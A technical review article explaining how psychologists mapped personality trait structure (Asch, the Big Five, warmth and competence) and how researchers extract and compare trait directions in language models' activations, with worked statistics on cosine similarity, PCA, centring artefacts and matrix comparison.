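# How personality traits are organised inside language models

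## Trait structure in people and in language models

Personality traits are lasting characteristics that people attribute to one another, such as kindness, diligence or cruelty. People see these traits as related, so someone who hears that a stranger is kind will usually expect the stranger to be generous too, and would be surprised to learn that the stranger is cruel. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe and judge each other. Researchers can record the numbers that a model computes while it processes a sentence, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to individual traits. It is an open question whether these patterns relate to each other as the traits do in people's minds, so that the pattern for kindness resembles the one for generosity and opposes the one for cruelty.

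The classic experiment on people is in Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). Students heard seven words describing one person: intelligent, skilful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious. A second group heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". Each student then went through a checklist of opposites and chose the word that fitted the person better. In the "warm" group, 91% chose "generous" over "ungenerous", while a large majority of the "cold" group chose "ungenerous". Ratings of happiness, humour, sociability and popularity shifted in the same way. Honesty, strength, seriousness and reliability barely shifted, which is evidence that "warm" did not simply make the students like the person more, since that should have raised every good quality. Of another 56 students who heard the list without either word, 23 judged the person warm and the rest cold, and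 their other choices followed the same pattern.

Psychologists call such expectations about which traits go together an implicit personality theory. *Inferential Costs of Trait Centrality in Impression Formation* presents an account, going back to Jerome Bruner and Renato Tagiuri, in which people use the traits they know about to infer related traits they have not observed. A trait-relation matrix records these expectations as a table of the similarity between every pair of traits. These tables are much alike whatever people are judging. *Understanding trait impressions from faces* compares four of them, using data from Stolier and colleagues. One covers traits as abstract concepts, and the others cover impressions of faces, known people and social groups. Each table came from different participants, yet the tables correlate at 0.74 or above. In *Can conceptual beliefs shape impressions from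 voices?* (2026), people's beliefs about traits correlated with their impressions of voices at 0.63, compared with 0.67 for faces.

A trait's implications depend partly on the other traits in the description, and a table of this kind averages over those differences by giving one number per pair. In another of Asch's lists, "warm" appeared with "obedient", "weak" and "shallow", and one student interpreted the warmth as "a dog-like affection".

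### Trait words and the Big Five

Any study of trait structure needs a list of traits, and many psychologists took theirs from the dictionary. They justified this with the lexical hypothesis, which holds that language has words for most of the personality differences that matter to people in daily life. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) traces the path from this idea to the Big Five. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged English dictionary and listed almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Raymond Cattell started from the 4,500 that named stable traits and cut them down to 35 variables, mainly because factor-analysing a longer list was too laborious in the 1940s.

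To do a factor analysis, researchers ask many people to rate themselves, or someone they know, on every word in the list. For each pair of words, they then calculate how closely the ratings rise and fall together from one person to the next. Talkative people, for instance, tend to get high ratings for "energetic" and "assertive" as well. Next, the researchers look for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for all these correlations. Every word gets a loading on every factor, a number for how strongly the word goes with it. Finally, the researchers name each factor by deciding what its high-loading words have in common.

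Cattell concluded that there were 12 factors, but others who reanalysed his correlations could not confirm them. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five recurring factors in the correlations from eight samples. Psychologists now call them extraversion (talkative, energetic), agreeableness (good-natured, cooperative), conscientiousness (orderly, dependable), neuroticism (easily upset rather than calm) and openness, which was originally called "culture". Lewis Goldberg named them the Big Five in 1981 because each is very broad, not because he thought a personality has only five traits. In 1990 Goldberg started afresh with 1,710 adjectives and found the same five factors, which eased the worry that they were an artefact of Cattell's 35 variables. A shorter list of 475 common adjectives gave nearly the same result whether people rated themselves or their peers.

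The best-known rival to the five-factor model has six factors. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee built it from studies of trait words in several European and Asian languages. They called it HEXACO, for honesty-humility (the new factor), emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. John and colleagues thought in 2008 that it was too early to judge the model, because independent teams had rarely managed to replicate factors beyond the five.

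Openness is a weak spot in the Big Five. In German studies this factor appears as intellect, and in Dutch studies as something closer to rebelliousness. Much of the difference probably arose because the Dutch team left out words for intellect and talent, while the German team included them. Two Italian teams started from the same dictionary material and still found different factors. The dimensions that come out of a factor analysis depend on the words that went in, whether the data come from a questionnaire or a language model.

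### Warmth and competence

Other psychologists studied how people form impressions of each other, and they arrived at two dimensions. Seymour Rosenberg, Carnot Nelson and P. S. Vivekananthan (1968) gave students 64 trait words and asked them to sort the words into piles, with traits that tend to go together in the same pile. Friendly and Glucksberg (1970), in *On the Description of Subcultural Lexicons*, reused the method and set out its steps. First, count the participants who put words i and j into different piles, and call this number d_ij. Then compare the two words' counts with every word k in the list:

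S_ij = Σ_k (d_ik − d_jk)²

The score S_ij is low when participants separated both words from the same other words, even if they seldom put the two in the same pile. Multidimensional scaling turns the scores into a map where each word is a point and more dissimilar words lie further apart. The researcher fits the map in one dimension, then two, then three, and stops when another dimension hardly improves the fit. The map's axes have no labels, so a new group of people rates the same words for some quality, such as social desirability, and a regression finds the direction across the map along which those ratings rise.

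Two dimensions were enough to map the 64 words in the 1968 study. One ran from words like "warm", "sociable" and "good-natured" to their opposites. The other, almost at right angles to it, ran from "intelligent", "persistent" and "industrious" to theirs. Rosenberg's team described these as a social and an intellectual axis, each going from good to bad. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, call them warmth and competence, and argue that they cover what a person most needs to know about a stranger, which is whether the stranger means well and is able to act on those intentions. The two axes also help explain the experiment with "warm" and "cold", which changed impressions of the person's social qualities but not the intellectual ones.

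Fiske and colleagues also hold that people judge warmth before competence and give it more weight. Writers often cite the 1946 experiment for this, but Nauts and colleagues (2014), in a replication also titled *Forming Impressions of Personality*, point out that the claim does not readily follow from the original data. For the study of language models, it matters more that both axes run from good to bad, so neither is a neutral description. In one study of 200 trait terms that Fiske's team cites, warmth and competence together accounted for 97% of the variance in people's overall evaluations. An axis that looks like warmth in a language model could therefore reflect little more than approval.

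The number of dimensions is not always two. Friendly and Glucksberg asked 15 freshmen and 15 seniors at Princeton to sort 60 words, 20 of them campus slang. Two dimensions were enough to describe how the freshmen sorted the words. The seniors' sorting needed a third, a local kind of social standing that separated a "faceman" (an attractive student who makes a good first impression) from a "lunch" (a graceless one). In *Unconstrained Descriptions of Facebook Profile Pictures*, Connor and colleagues (2024) object that Rosenberg's team chose 39 of its 64 words for comparison with Asch's results, and so built earlier theory into the list. They had 2,188 people describe 1,000 profile pictures in their own words. A factor analysis of the 500 most common descriptions gave 13 interpretable factors. These included warmth, split into sociability and morality, and competence, split into ability and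 assertiveness, as well as gender, age, race, fitness and stylishness. Some of the extra factors are unsurprising, because photographs show clothes and bodies, which lists of traits leave out, but the results still show that people notice more than warmth and competence.

The five-dimensional and two-dimensional structures are compatible because they describe different levels of organisation. Goldberg (1993), in *The structure of phenotypic personality traits*, arranges trait words in a hierarchy. Narrow traits sit at the bottom, and the Big Five occupy the highest level that still describes behaviour. Above them is only general evaluation, the judgement that someone is good or bad. Traits that are separate at one level merge at higher ones. For example, the intellectual axis of 1968 has both "intelligent" and "industrious" at its good end, whereas the Big Five divide them between openness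 and conscientiousness. John and colleagues note that structures with two or three factors are often more robust across languages than the full five, as one would expect if fine distinctions vary more between languages than coarse ones.

The tasks also differ. The Big Five come mostly from ratings of real people, while the two axes of 1968 come from judgements about which words belong together. The data overlap, because a rater who has seen little of someone fills the gaps with expectations about which traits go together. But because the tasks differ, a study that finds either the Big Five or the broad axes of warmth and competence in a language model has not refuted the other structure.

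### Activations, training and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass this list through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list, draws in information from earlier tokens, and adds its result to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

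An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model whose activations have 3,584 numbers each. One can treat each activation as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. In the sentence "She gave the waiter her last ten dollars", the activation at "dollars" can hold information about the woman's generosity as well as about money, because the layers have added information from the earlier words.

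The values of these numbers depend on training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts its weights to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues any text it is given, such as a recipe or a murderer's confession. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and has a fairly steady manner. Some developers release both versions, and *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama models in base and instruction-tuned form. Such pairs are useful because a trait structure that already exists in the base model must have come from pretraining, while one that exists only in the assistant points to post-training.

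Finding traits in a model's activations relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept can correspond to a direction in activation space. For example, a researcher can have a model produce many passages of kind behaviour and many of cruel behaviour, average the activations for each set, and subtract the cruel average from the kind one. The result is a vector that points from cruelty towards kindness. The researcher can then measure how far along this vector a new passage lies, or add the vector to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering, and see whether the text becomes kinder. Earlier work had found such directions for truth, sycophancy and the refusal of requests. The claim that models work this way in general is still a hypothesis. A single vector for kindness also has the same limitation as a single entry in a trait-relation matrix,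 because it averages over every setting in which kindness appeared.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the arrows for two traits point in the same direction. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for right angles, to 1 for the same direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two arrows picked at random will almost certainly be close to right angles, so a high similarity between kindness and generosity would need an explanation, either in the model or in how the researchers built the arrows.

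### Three questions about a model's personality

Some people use "a language model's personality" to mean the personality the model shows. They might call a chatbot agreeable and conscientious after giving it a Big Five questionnaire or reading many of its replies. Others mean what the model represents about personality. A chatbot that is always polite can still write a convincing villain, so it must hold information about cruelty that its own manner does not display. Similarly, Geng and colleagues studied activations because a model's output does not always reflect the mechanism that produced it.

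Trait structure is how a model's representations of traits relate to one another. For example, the direction for kindness may lie near the one for generosity and oppose the one for cruelty, and a few broad axes may account for most of the variation among hundreds of traits. Geng and colleagues found that the relations in their model closely match those in human ratings.

Two models could give identical answers to a personality questionnaire and both have clear directions for kindness and generosity, but those directions could be at right angles in one model and almost parallel in the other. Steering the first model towards kindness might leave its generosity unchanged, while the same push in the second would probably raise both. This prediction needs its own test because, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a trait geometry that matches people's does not establish that the model uses it.

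Asch similarly distinguished how observers expect traits to combine from how traits actually combine in a person. A model's trait directions come from its processing of text about all kinds of characters, so their arrangement is primarily evidence of how the model represents people in general. Finding out how much of that arrangement carries over to the assistant's own behaviour requires further experiments.

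## How trait directions are extracted and compared

### The contrastive method

Many studies of trait directions use the method introduced in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), or a variant of it. The method is an automated pipeline that takes a trait's name and a short description and returns a vector. Anthropic tested it on two small open models, mostly for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up, and also for politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Wu and Henriksson's *Persona Matters* (2026) rebuilt the pipeline for seven similar traits and described each step.

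To extract a direction for impoliteness, for example, the researchers write five instructions that tell the model to be rude and five that tell it to be courteous. They put each instruction in the system prompt, the text that sets up a chatbot before the user's first message. The model answers the same 20 questions under every instruction, which gives 100 combinations for rudeness and 100 for courtesy. The questions have to be the same on both sides because an answer about gardening and one about tax produce different activations, whatever their tone.

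Some of the answers will not show the trait. A model may refuse to be cruel, or write nonsense when told to be funny. A second language model therefore acts as a judge and scores every answer from 0 to 100. Wu and Henriksson kept only answers that scored at least 50 for the trait and at least 50 for coherence. They ran each remaining answer through the model along with its prompt, recorded the activations at every layer, and averaged them over the tokens of the answer. The last step averages over answers and subtracts:

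v = (mean activation of the rude answers) − (mean activation of the courteous answers)

This gives one vector per layer, pointing from courtesy towards rudeness.

The meaning of a trait vector depends on what the researcher subtracts. *BILLY* (2025) subtracts answers written under a neutral prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", rather than answers that express an opposite trait. A vector for an environmentalist then contains whatever distinguishes an environmentalist from other people, plus whatever distinguishes any played character from the default assistant. All vectors made this way share the second component. Subtracting answers that express an opposite trait should remove more of it, because the model is playing a character in both sets of answers.

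Filtering can also mix a topic into a trait vector. If the cruel answers that pass the judge are mostly about revenge, while the kind answers cover every question, the vector will point partly towards the topic of revenge. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a question only if its positive answer scores at least 50 and its negative answer scores below 50. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 240 traits and required at least ten prompt pairs with scores 50 or more points apart.

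Anthropic checks a vector v by steering with it, which replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model towards the opposite of the trait. Models steered with the "evil" vector began to write about unethical acts. This shows that the vector affects the trait, but a vector that mixed cruelty with carelessness could also pass the test.

### Regression probes

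The contrastive method sorts text into two camps, whereas a regression probe uses graded scores. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, among them Tony Soprano. This gave every character five trait scores and a description in its own voice. The model then answered ten general questions in a manner consistent with each description, and the researchers recorded its activations. For each trait and layer they fitted

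s = w·a + b + error

where s is a trait score, a is the average activation for characters with that score, and w·a multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Least squares chooses the w and b that make the squared errors as small as possible, and w serves as the trait direction.

Regression probes and differences of means can disagree even on the same activations. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, one for a character's kindness and one for its generosity, both on the same scale and correlated at 0.6 across characters. Regression can predict kindness from the first coordinate alone and generosity from the second, so its directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. A difference of means compares the average kind character with the average unkind one. The kind characters are also more generous, so the kindness vector points along (1, 0.6). The generosity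 vector likewise points along (0.6, 1), and the cosine between them is 0.88. This cosine is higher because a difference of means includes everything that changes along with a trait, while a regression probe isolates what predicts the trait when the other is held fixed. The low overlap that Frising and Balcells found between their Big Five probes is therefore compatible with high overlap between contrastive vectors.

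A probe also has far more weights than data points to fit them. Ten five-point items allow only 41 different scores per trait, so averaging by score leaves at most 41 points for any one question, while an activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 coordinates. Many different vectors would fit those points perfectly, so the probe has to be tested on new material. Frising and Balcells used adjectives with known links to each trait, and their probes separated the positive adjectives from the negative ones, most cleanly in the middle to late layers. The trait scores came from the same model as the activations, so the probes track how Llama rates the characters, which might differ from how human readers would rate them.

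### Cosine similarity and the trait-relation matrix

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = Σ_k u_k v_k / √(Σ_k u_k² × Σ_k v_k²)

The numerator of the cosine is large when the two vectors have large values of the same sign in the same positions. Dividing by the two lengths prevents a trait that the model expresses vividly from looking more similar to every other trait just because its vector is long. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, first scale each vector to length 1, so the numerator alone gives the cosine.

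For n trait vectors, the entries of the trait-relation matrix are

M_ij = cos(v_i, v_j)

Each trait has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the table is symmetric, so a table of n traits contains n(n − 1)/2 distinct comparisons. Five traits give 10 comparisons, and 240 traits give 28,680. Some researchers fill the table with Pearson correlations, which are cosine similarities computed after subtracting from each vector the average of its coordinates. Geng and colleagues tried both measures and got the same agreement with human ratings to four decimal places.

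### What a correlation runs over

A correlation between kindness and generosity always runs over a set of cases, and different sets make for different claims.

| Cases | Numbers that the researcher lines up | Meaning of a high correlation |
|---|---|---|
| People | Each person's scores on the two traits | Kind people tend to be generous |
| Models | Each model's scores on the two traits | Models that act kindly tend to act generously |
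| Portrayed characters | Each character's scores on the two traits | Characters portrayed as kind tend to be portrayed as generous |
| Activation coordinates | The two trait vectors, number by number | The two directions in one model point a similar way |

None of these implies the others. For example, if companies that train their models to be kind also train them to be generous, the two traits will correlate across models, even if their directions are at right angles inside every model. Correlations across models also rest on few independent cases, because many models are derived from one another or closely related.

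*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares human survey respondents with simulated ones. It calculates the correlations among 15 answers across the same 12,442 respondents three times, once with the people's own answers and once each with the answers that Gemini and GPT-5-mini gave in their place. The formula and the number of cases are the same each time, but the first set of correlations describes people, while the other two describe characters portrayed by a model.

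Geng and colleagues compare matrices that fall under two different rows of the table. Each entry in their human matrix is computed across 2,000 fictional characters, and each entry in their model matrix is computed across 3,584 activation coordinates. It is reasonable to compare the patterns of high and low values in the two matrices, but an entry of 0.6 does not mean the same thing in both. The 3,584 coordinates are also not independent observations, so the usual significance test for a single correlation does not apply to the model matrix.

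### Reducing many traits to a few dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) treats each trait vector as a point and looks for the directions along which the points spread out most. The standard version subtracts the mean vector m and computes

C = (1/n) Σ_i (v_i − m)(v_i − m)ᵀ

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning. The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance along the k-th component, and that component's share of the total variance is λ_k / Σ_j λ_j. If PC1 has a share of 40%, a single number per trait, its position along PC1, captures 40% of the variation among the vectors. Longer vectors have more influence on the components unless the researcher first scales all the vectors to the same length.

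Frising and Balcells also computed the directions along which activations varied most. At the last token of the prompt, these were almost at right angles to the probes that predicted trait scores, so the directions of greatest variance are not necessarily the most relevant to personality traits.

The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (Σ_k λ_k)² / Σ_k λ_k²

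The participation ratio equals 1 when all the variation lies along one line and d when it spreads evenly over d dimensions, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains. Four components with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the variation give a ratio of 3.3. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer version of rank, the number of dimensions with any variation. The ratio never exceeds the rank, and small components add little to the ratio.

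Factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five, sets aside a part e_i of each measure x_i that belongs to that measure alone:

x_i = L_i1 f_1 + … + L_ik f_k + e_i

Here the f are the factors and the L are the loadings. If the factors are uncorrelated and the measures standardised, the predicted correlation between measures i and j is L_i1 L_j1 + … + L_ik L_jk. PCA has no measure-specific term e_i and describes all the variation, including noise in a single trait, while the factors in factor analysis account only for variation that several measures share. Factor analysis suits ratings of people or characters better than trait vectors from one model, because the vectors' coordinates are not a sample from any population.

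### A shared component and two wrong answers

A component that every vector has in common can distort all these statistics. Suppose a model represents five traits by unit vectors e₁ to e₅ at right angles to each other, so that every pairwise cosine is 0. The extraction method then adds the same piece to all five, perhaps because every positive prompt asks for a performance and every negative prompt asks for ordinary behaviour. Let this piece have length 2 and point along a unit vector u at right angles to the others:

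v_i = e_i + 2u

Each new vector has a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5. The dot product of any two is 2 × 2 = 4, because they overlap only in u. Every pairwise cosine is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, and five unrelated traits look like near-synonyms. In PCA without centring, PC1 accounts for 84% of the total squared length, and the participation ratio drops from 5 to 1.4.

The obvious remedy is to subtract the mean of the five vectors. That removes 2u completely, but it also subtracts a fifth of each e from every vector. The squared length of each vector is now 4/5 and the dot product of any two is −1/5, so every cosine becomes

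(−1/5) / (4/5) = −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25

The true value is 0, so both 0.8 and −0.25 are wrong. The −0.25 results from centring, which makes the five vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all be at right angles. For n traits with this structure, centring gives −1/(n − 1), or about −0.004 for 240 traits, so it distorts a study of the Big Five far more than a study of hundreds of traits.

Activations can also share a constant offset, but this does not affect contrastive vectors. Transformer activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone, and in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) no model had a negative cosine even between opposite emotions. The best-separated pair, loving and hostile, had a cosine of 0.182. The study used 20 emotionally neutral sentences as a baseline to judge how much of the similarity was unrelated to emotion. *Cross-modal Steering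 Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that a constant offset cancels when one mean is subtracted from another, so centring the activations does not change a contrastive vector. The 2u in the example does not cancel, because it is part of the difference between the two sets of answers. Only subtracting the mean of the trait vectors can remove it.

Whether to remove the component that the trait vectors share depends on what it represents. If a researcher names all of the Big Five by their desirable ends, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism, the five vectors would share a general good-bad component, and centring them by subtracting their mean would delete a finding. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) had mixed results from centring when it compared the similarity of 169 demographic groups in a model's activations with survey data. Subtracting the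 mean raised the overall correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group on which the study tried it.

The choice of which pole to name also affects PCA if the vectors are centred first. Neuroticism and emotional stability are one scale read in opposite directions, so the vector for one is minus the vector for the other. PCA without centring depends only on the products v_i v_iᵀ, and (−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ, so reversing a trait moves it to the opposite side of each axis but leaves the components and their shares unchanged. Centred PCA also depends on the mean, which shifts by 2v_k/n when trait k is reversed, so its components can change.

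In the five-vector example, PC1 accounts for 84% of the variation without centring, whether or not the fifth trait is reversed. With centring, the original vectors give four equal components of 25% each. Reversing the fifth trait raises PC1 to 82%, because four vectors now contain +2u and one contains −2u, so subtracting the mean no longer removes the u component. The same five scales can therefore look four-dimensional or nearly one-dimensional, depending on which end of one scale is treated as positive. This problem arises for two-ended scales such as joyful–miserable, whose order is arbitrary. Lu and colleagues also subtract the mean before running PCA, but they avoid the problem because their vectors represent roles such as "pirate", which have no opposite pole.

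### Comparing two structures

To compare two systems, a researcher has to compare how traits relate to one another in each system, or rotate one system's axes to match the other's. Individual coordinates can't be compared directly, because coordinate 17 of an activation in Llama does not correspond to coordinate 17 in Qwen, and people have no such coordinates.

The Mantel test compares two trait-relation matrices, A and B, over the same traits. Its statistic is the ordinary correlation between their entries, with each pair of traits counted once:

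r_M = Pearson(A_ij, B_ij) over all pairs with i < j

The correlation r_M is high when the trait pairs that are most similar in one matrix are also the most similar in the other. Each trait appears in many pairs, so the entries are not independent. The test therefore shuffles the trait labels of one matrix, moving rows and columns together, and recomputes r_M thousands of times to see how often a random ordering gives a value at least as high. Five traits have only 120 orderings, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/120, about 0.008.

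A significant Mantel test rules out little more than a chance match between the two matrices. If every trait had a desirability score d_i and both matrices consisted of the products d_i × d_j, the Mantel correlation would be 1, even though the matrices reflected only desirability. The correlation also does not depend on the overall level of the entries, so a component that raised every cosine by 0.3 would not change it.

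Factor loadings need more care, because the axes of a factor solution are not unique. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* explains that one can rotate the axes in infinitely many ways without changing how well the factors fit the data. Two groups with identical structures can therefore end up with quite different loadings. Orthogonal Procrustes rotation deals with this. Given two tables of positions or loadings, A and B, with a row for each trait and the same number of columns, it finds the rotation Q (reflections allowed) that brings A as close as possible to B:

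D = min_Q ‖AQ − B‖², with QᵀQ = I

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the squared entries in each table add up to 1, D ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 when no rotation improves the match. Rotation preserves every angle within A, so it cannot create similarities among the traits.

However, rotation can itself create a match between the tables. Any five vectors at right angles will rotate exactly onto any other five, whatever traits they represent, so a perfect fit between two such sets is not evidence that their traits correspond. Researchers therefore need to keep the number of dimensions small, use many more traits than dimensions, and check the fit against random data.

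After the rotation, psychologists usually compare the factors one at a time with Tucker's congruence coefficient. For loadings x_i and y_i of the same traits on two factors, it is

φ = Σ_i x_i y_i / √(Σ_i x_i² × Σ_i y_i²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient has the same formula as cosine similarity, as *Psychometric Properties of the Millon Clinical Multiaxial Inventory–III* notes, but here it is calculated over traits instead of activation coordinates. *On Great Ape Personality Structure* recommends the procedure for comparing ratings of chimpanzees and gives the usual interpretation, in which 0.85 to 0.94 is a fair match and 0.95 or above means that the factors are equal. According to *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, values above 0.85 are higher than 95% of those that rotation produces from random data. The thresholds are still conventions. *A Modified Tucker's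 Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* reports proposals from 0.80 to 0.95 and describes most of them as rules of thumb.

Congruence can also overstate the similarity of factors whose loadings all have the same sign. For example, if four traits have loadings of 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 on one factor and 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 on another, the congruence is 0.97, which is high enough for the factors to count as equal, but the Pearson correlation between the two sets of loadings is 0. This overstatement is most likely for a general good-bad factor, with every trait scored towards its desirable end.

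### How measurement can bias the map

Post-training teaches models not to be cruel or dishonest, so they refuse some prompts for bad traits and give fewer usable answers. Geng and colleagues found that prompts that only named the trait produced too few examples of the harmful end on a third of their morally loaded scales, so they used fictional characters to get around this. Dropping such traits leaves fewer bad traits to compare, which makes a good-bad dimension harder to detect. Keeping the refusals in the data is worse, because the vectors for cruelty, deceit and greed would then all contain a "refusing" component and look more alike than the traits are.

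**Judge errors.** Four people checked 100 of the answers from the study by Geng and colleagues. Of the answers that the judge had kept, they assigned 79% to the intended pole and 6% to the opposite pole, and found 15% ambiguous. If such errors were random and equally common at both poles, and the ambiguous answers lay midway between the poles, the resulting vector would be 0.79 − 0.06 = 0.73 times as long as one without errors, but it would point the same way, so its cosines with other vectors would not change.

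Systematic errors are more dangerous. A judge that scores friendly answers as honest will select friendly answers for both traits, which makes the two vectors more similar. Judges are language models trained on much the same kind of text as the models under study, so they may well associate the same traits with each other. The instructions are another source of variation. *PERSONA* (2026) changed the model that wrote the contrasting prompts and found that larger models gave slightly better results. However, it measured how well the vectors steered a model, and two sets of vectors could steer equally well even if the angles between trait vectors differed from one set to the other.

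A vector computed from few examples is noisy: another sample would give a different vector, and these random differences push cosines between traits towards 0. Researchers can measure the noise by splitting the examples in half and computing a vector from each half. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, the cosine between the two vectors was usually 0.91 or more, but it was as low as 0.45 for some image vectors. Two traits measured that badly could have a cosine of only 0.45 even if their true directions were identical.

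**Choice of layer.** Every layer has its own vectors and map. Wu and Henriksson fixed one layer near the middle of each model before running their experiments, and Lu and colleagues also used the middle layer. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one that best matches human ratings will overstate the match. Geng and colleagues reported layer 20 of 28, where their agreement peaked. They note that Anthropic had earlier chosen the same layer in the same model for unrelated traits, which makes it less likely that layer 20 stood out by chance.

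**Near-synonyms.** The results of PCA, like those of factor analysis, depend on which traits are on the list. Five traits at right angles give five components, each with 20% of the uncentred variation. Adding five exact synonyms for the first trait raises its component to 60% and lowers the participation ratio from 5 to 2.5, although the model has not changed. Synonyms also inflate a Mantel correlation, since almost any method will rate "kind" and "kindly" as similar. Geng and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison without the pairs that people treat as interchangeable.

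## Evidence from models' words and questionnaire answers

Researchers can study trait structure without access to a model's activations. They can see which adjectives a model uses to describe a person, or give the model a personality questionnaire, and then factor-analyse the results as psychologists do with ratings of people. Each analysis needs a substitute for the people being rated. Researchers recovered much of the human structure when they used single words or fictional authors as the substitute, but little of it when they treated each model as a person describing itself.

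### Adjectives in a fill-in-the-blank model

If the lexical hypothesis is right, a model trained on ordinary text should learn the structure of personality from it. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) tested this with 435 adjectives for which survey data already existed. In the survey, 583 people had rated themselves, someone else or both, which gave 899 sets of ratings. The correlations between adjectives across these sets yield the Big Five.

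Cutler and Condon built a second table from DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that fills in blanks in sentences. They gave it the sentence "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and kind personality", and did the same for every other adjective in place of "kind". Each time, they averaged the model's vectors at the two blanks to get one vector of 1,024 coordinates. The words in the blanks have to go with "kind", so its vector should reflect the traits the model predicts alongside kindness. Each coordinate is a row in the new table. The coordinates replace the ratings, so the data describe no actual people.

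Only the first three components had clear counterparts in the survey. Their Tucker congruences were 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, so only the first reached 0.85, the usual threshold for a fair match. The first component resembles agreeableness, with words like "amiable" and "generous" at one end. The second resembles extraversion and runs from "excitable" to "restrained". The third resembles conscientiousness and runs from "exacting" and "decisive" to "lax" and "gullible". Neuroticism and openness had no components of their own. The fourth component mixed "emotional" with "philosophical", and the fifth was the main component for only seven adjectives.

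The two tables mostly matched on which traits go together. Only 4.5% of adjective pairs had a statistically significant correlation in the survey and a correlation of the opposite sign in the model. The three components also appeared under most changes to the method, including with seven of eight different sentences and with the 1936 list of almost 18,000 terms. The choice of model mattered more. Large general-purpose models gave similar results, but a model trained to detect toxic comments produced a single dimension, so specialised training can reduce the number of dimensions.

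This study is partly about the model's internals, because the vector at a blank is an activation that later layers turn into word probabilities. Unlike a contrastive trait vector, this vector represents one word in one sentence and uses no examples of the trait or its opposite.

### Adjectives for fictional authors

Suh and colleagues used the output probabilities themselves, and the people rated were the narrators of 208 short stories. GPT-4 had written the stories for an earlier dataset. The dataset's creators prompted it for ten stories for each of the 32 combinations of high and low on the Big Five, told it not to mention the traits, and then removed stories that used trait words openly.

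Suh and colleagues gave each story to another model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, with a prompt asking for one adjective to describe the author. They recorded the probability of each of 100 adjectives from a standard Big Five list. A long adjective takes several tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

log P(adjective | story) = Σ_t log P(token_t | story, earlier tokens)

Common words have an advantage here. The average log-probability was −5.7 for "introverted" and −20.0 for "unenvious". The researchers therefore subtracted each adjective's average over all the stories, which leaves a measure of how much better the word fits this author than the others. They then split the centred table X, with a row for each story and a column for each adjective, by singular value decomposition:

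X = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V give the adjectives' loadings on each component, and U gives the stories' positions. The squared singular values in Σ show how much variance each component explains. Because the columns are centred, these are the same components PCA would find. The first five accounted for 74.3% of the variance, with a clear drop after the fifth.

To identify the components, the researchers checked how often a story's position on each one, positive or negative, matched the traits in GPT-4's instructions. Guessing would be right about half the time. The first component best matched extraversion (90%), the second openness (80%), the third agreeableness (82%), the fourth neuroticism (73%) and the fifth conscientiousness (80%).

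The number five is unsurprising, because the stories came from prompts that varied exactly five traits independently. The result shows that the models could recognise those traits in a story and connect them with suitable adjectives, which is informative but weaker than finding the Big Five in unselected text. Neuroticism and openness appeared here but not in DeBERTa because every story had a high or low setting for both traits, whereas nothing in Cutler and Condon's sentences made them prominent.

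The components also mix more traits than their labels suggest. "Careless" has the highest loading on the "extraversion" component. The ten strongest adjectives at one end of the "openness" component include "anxious", "distrustful" and "cold", but no word from the openness list. The other end has "energetic", "creative" and "generous", so the component looks at least as much like a good-bad axis as like openness. The 74.3% is therefore the share that five mixed components explain, not the share that the Big Five explain.

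Models evidently learn to connect stories with trait words in pretraining. In three of four pairs of Llama models, the components from the base model matched the story labels better than those from the instruction-tuned model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the base model's components averaged 79% accuracy and the instruction-tuned model's averaged 71%. In the fourth pair, the two were nearly equal.

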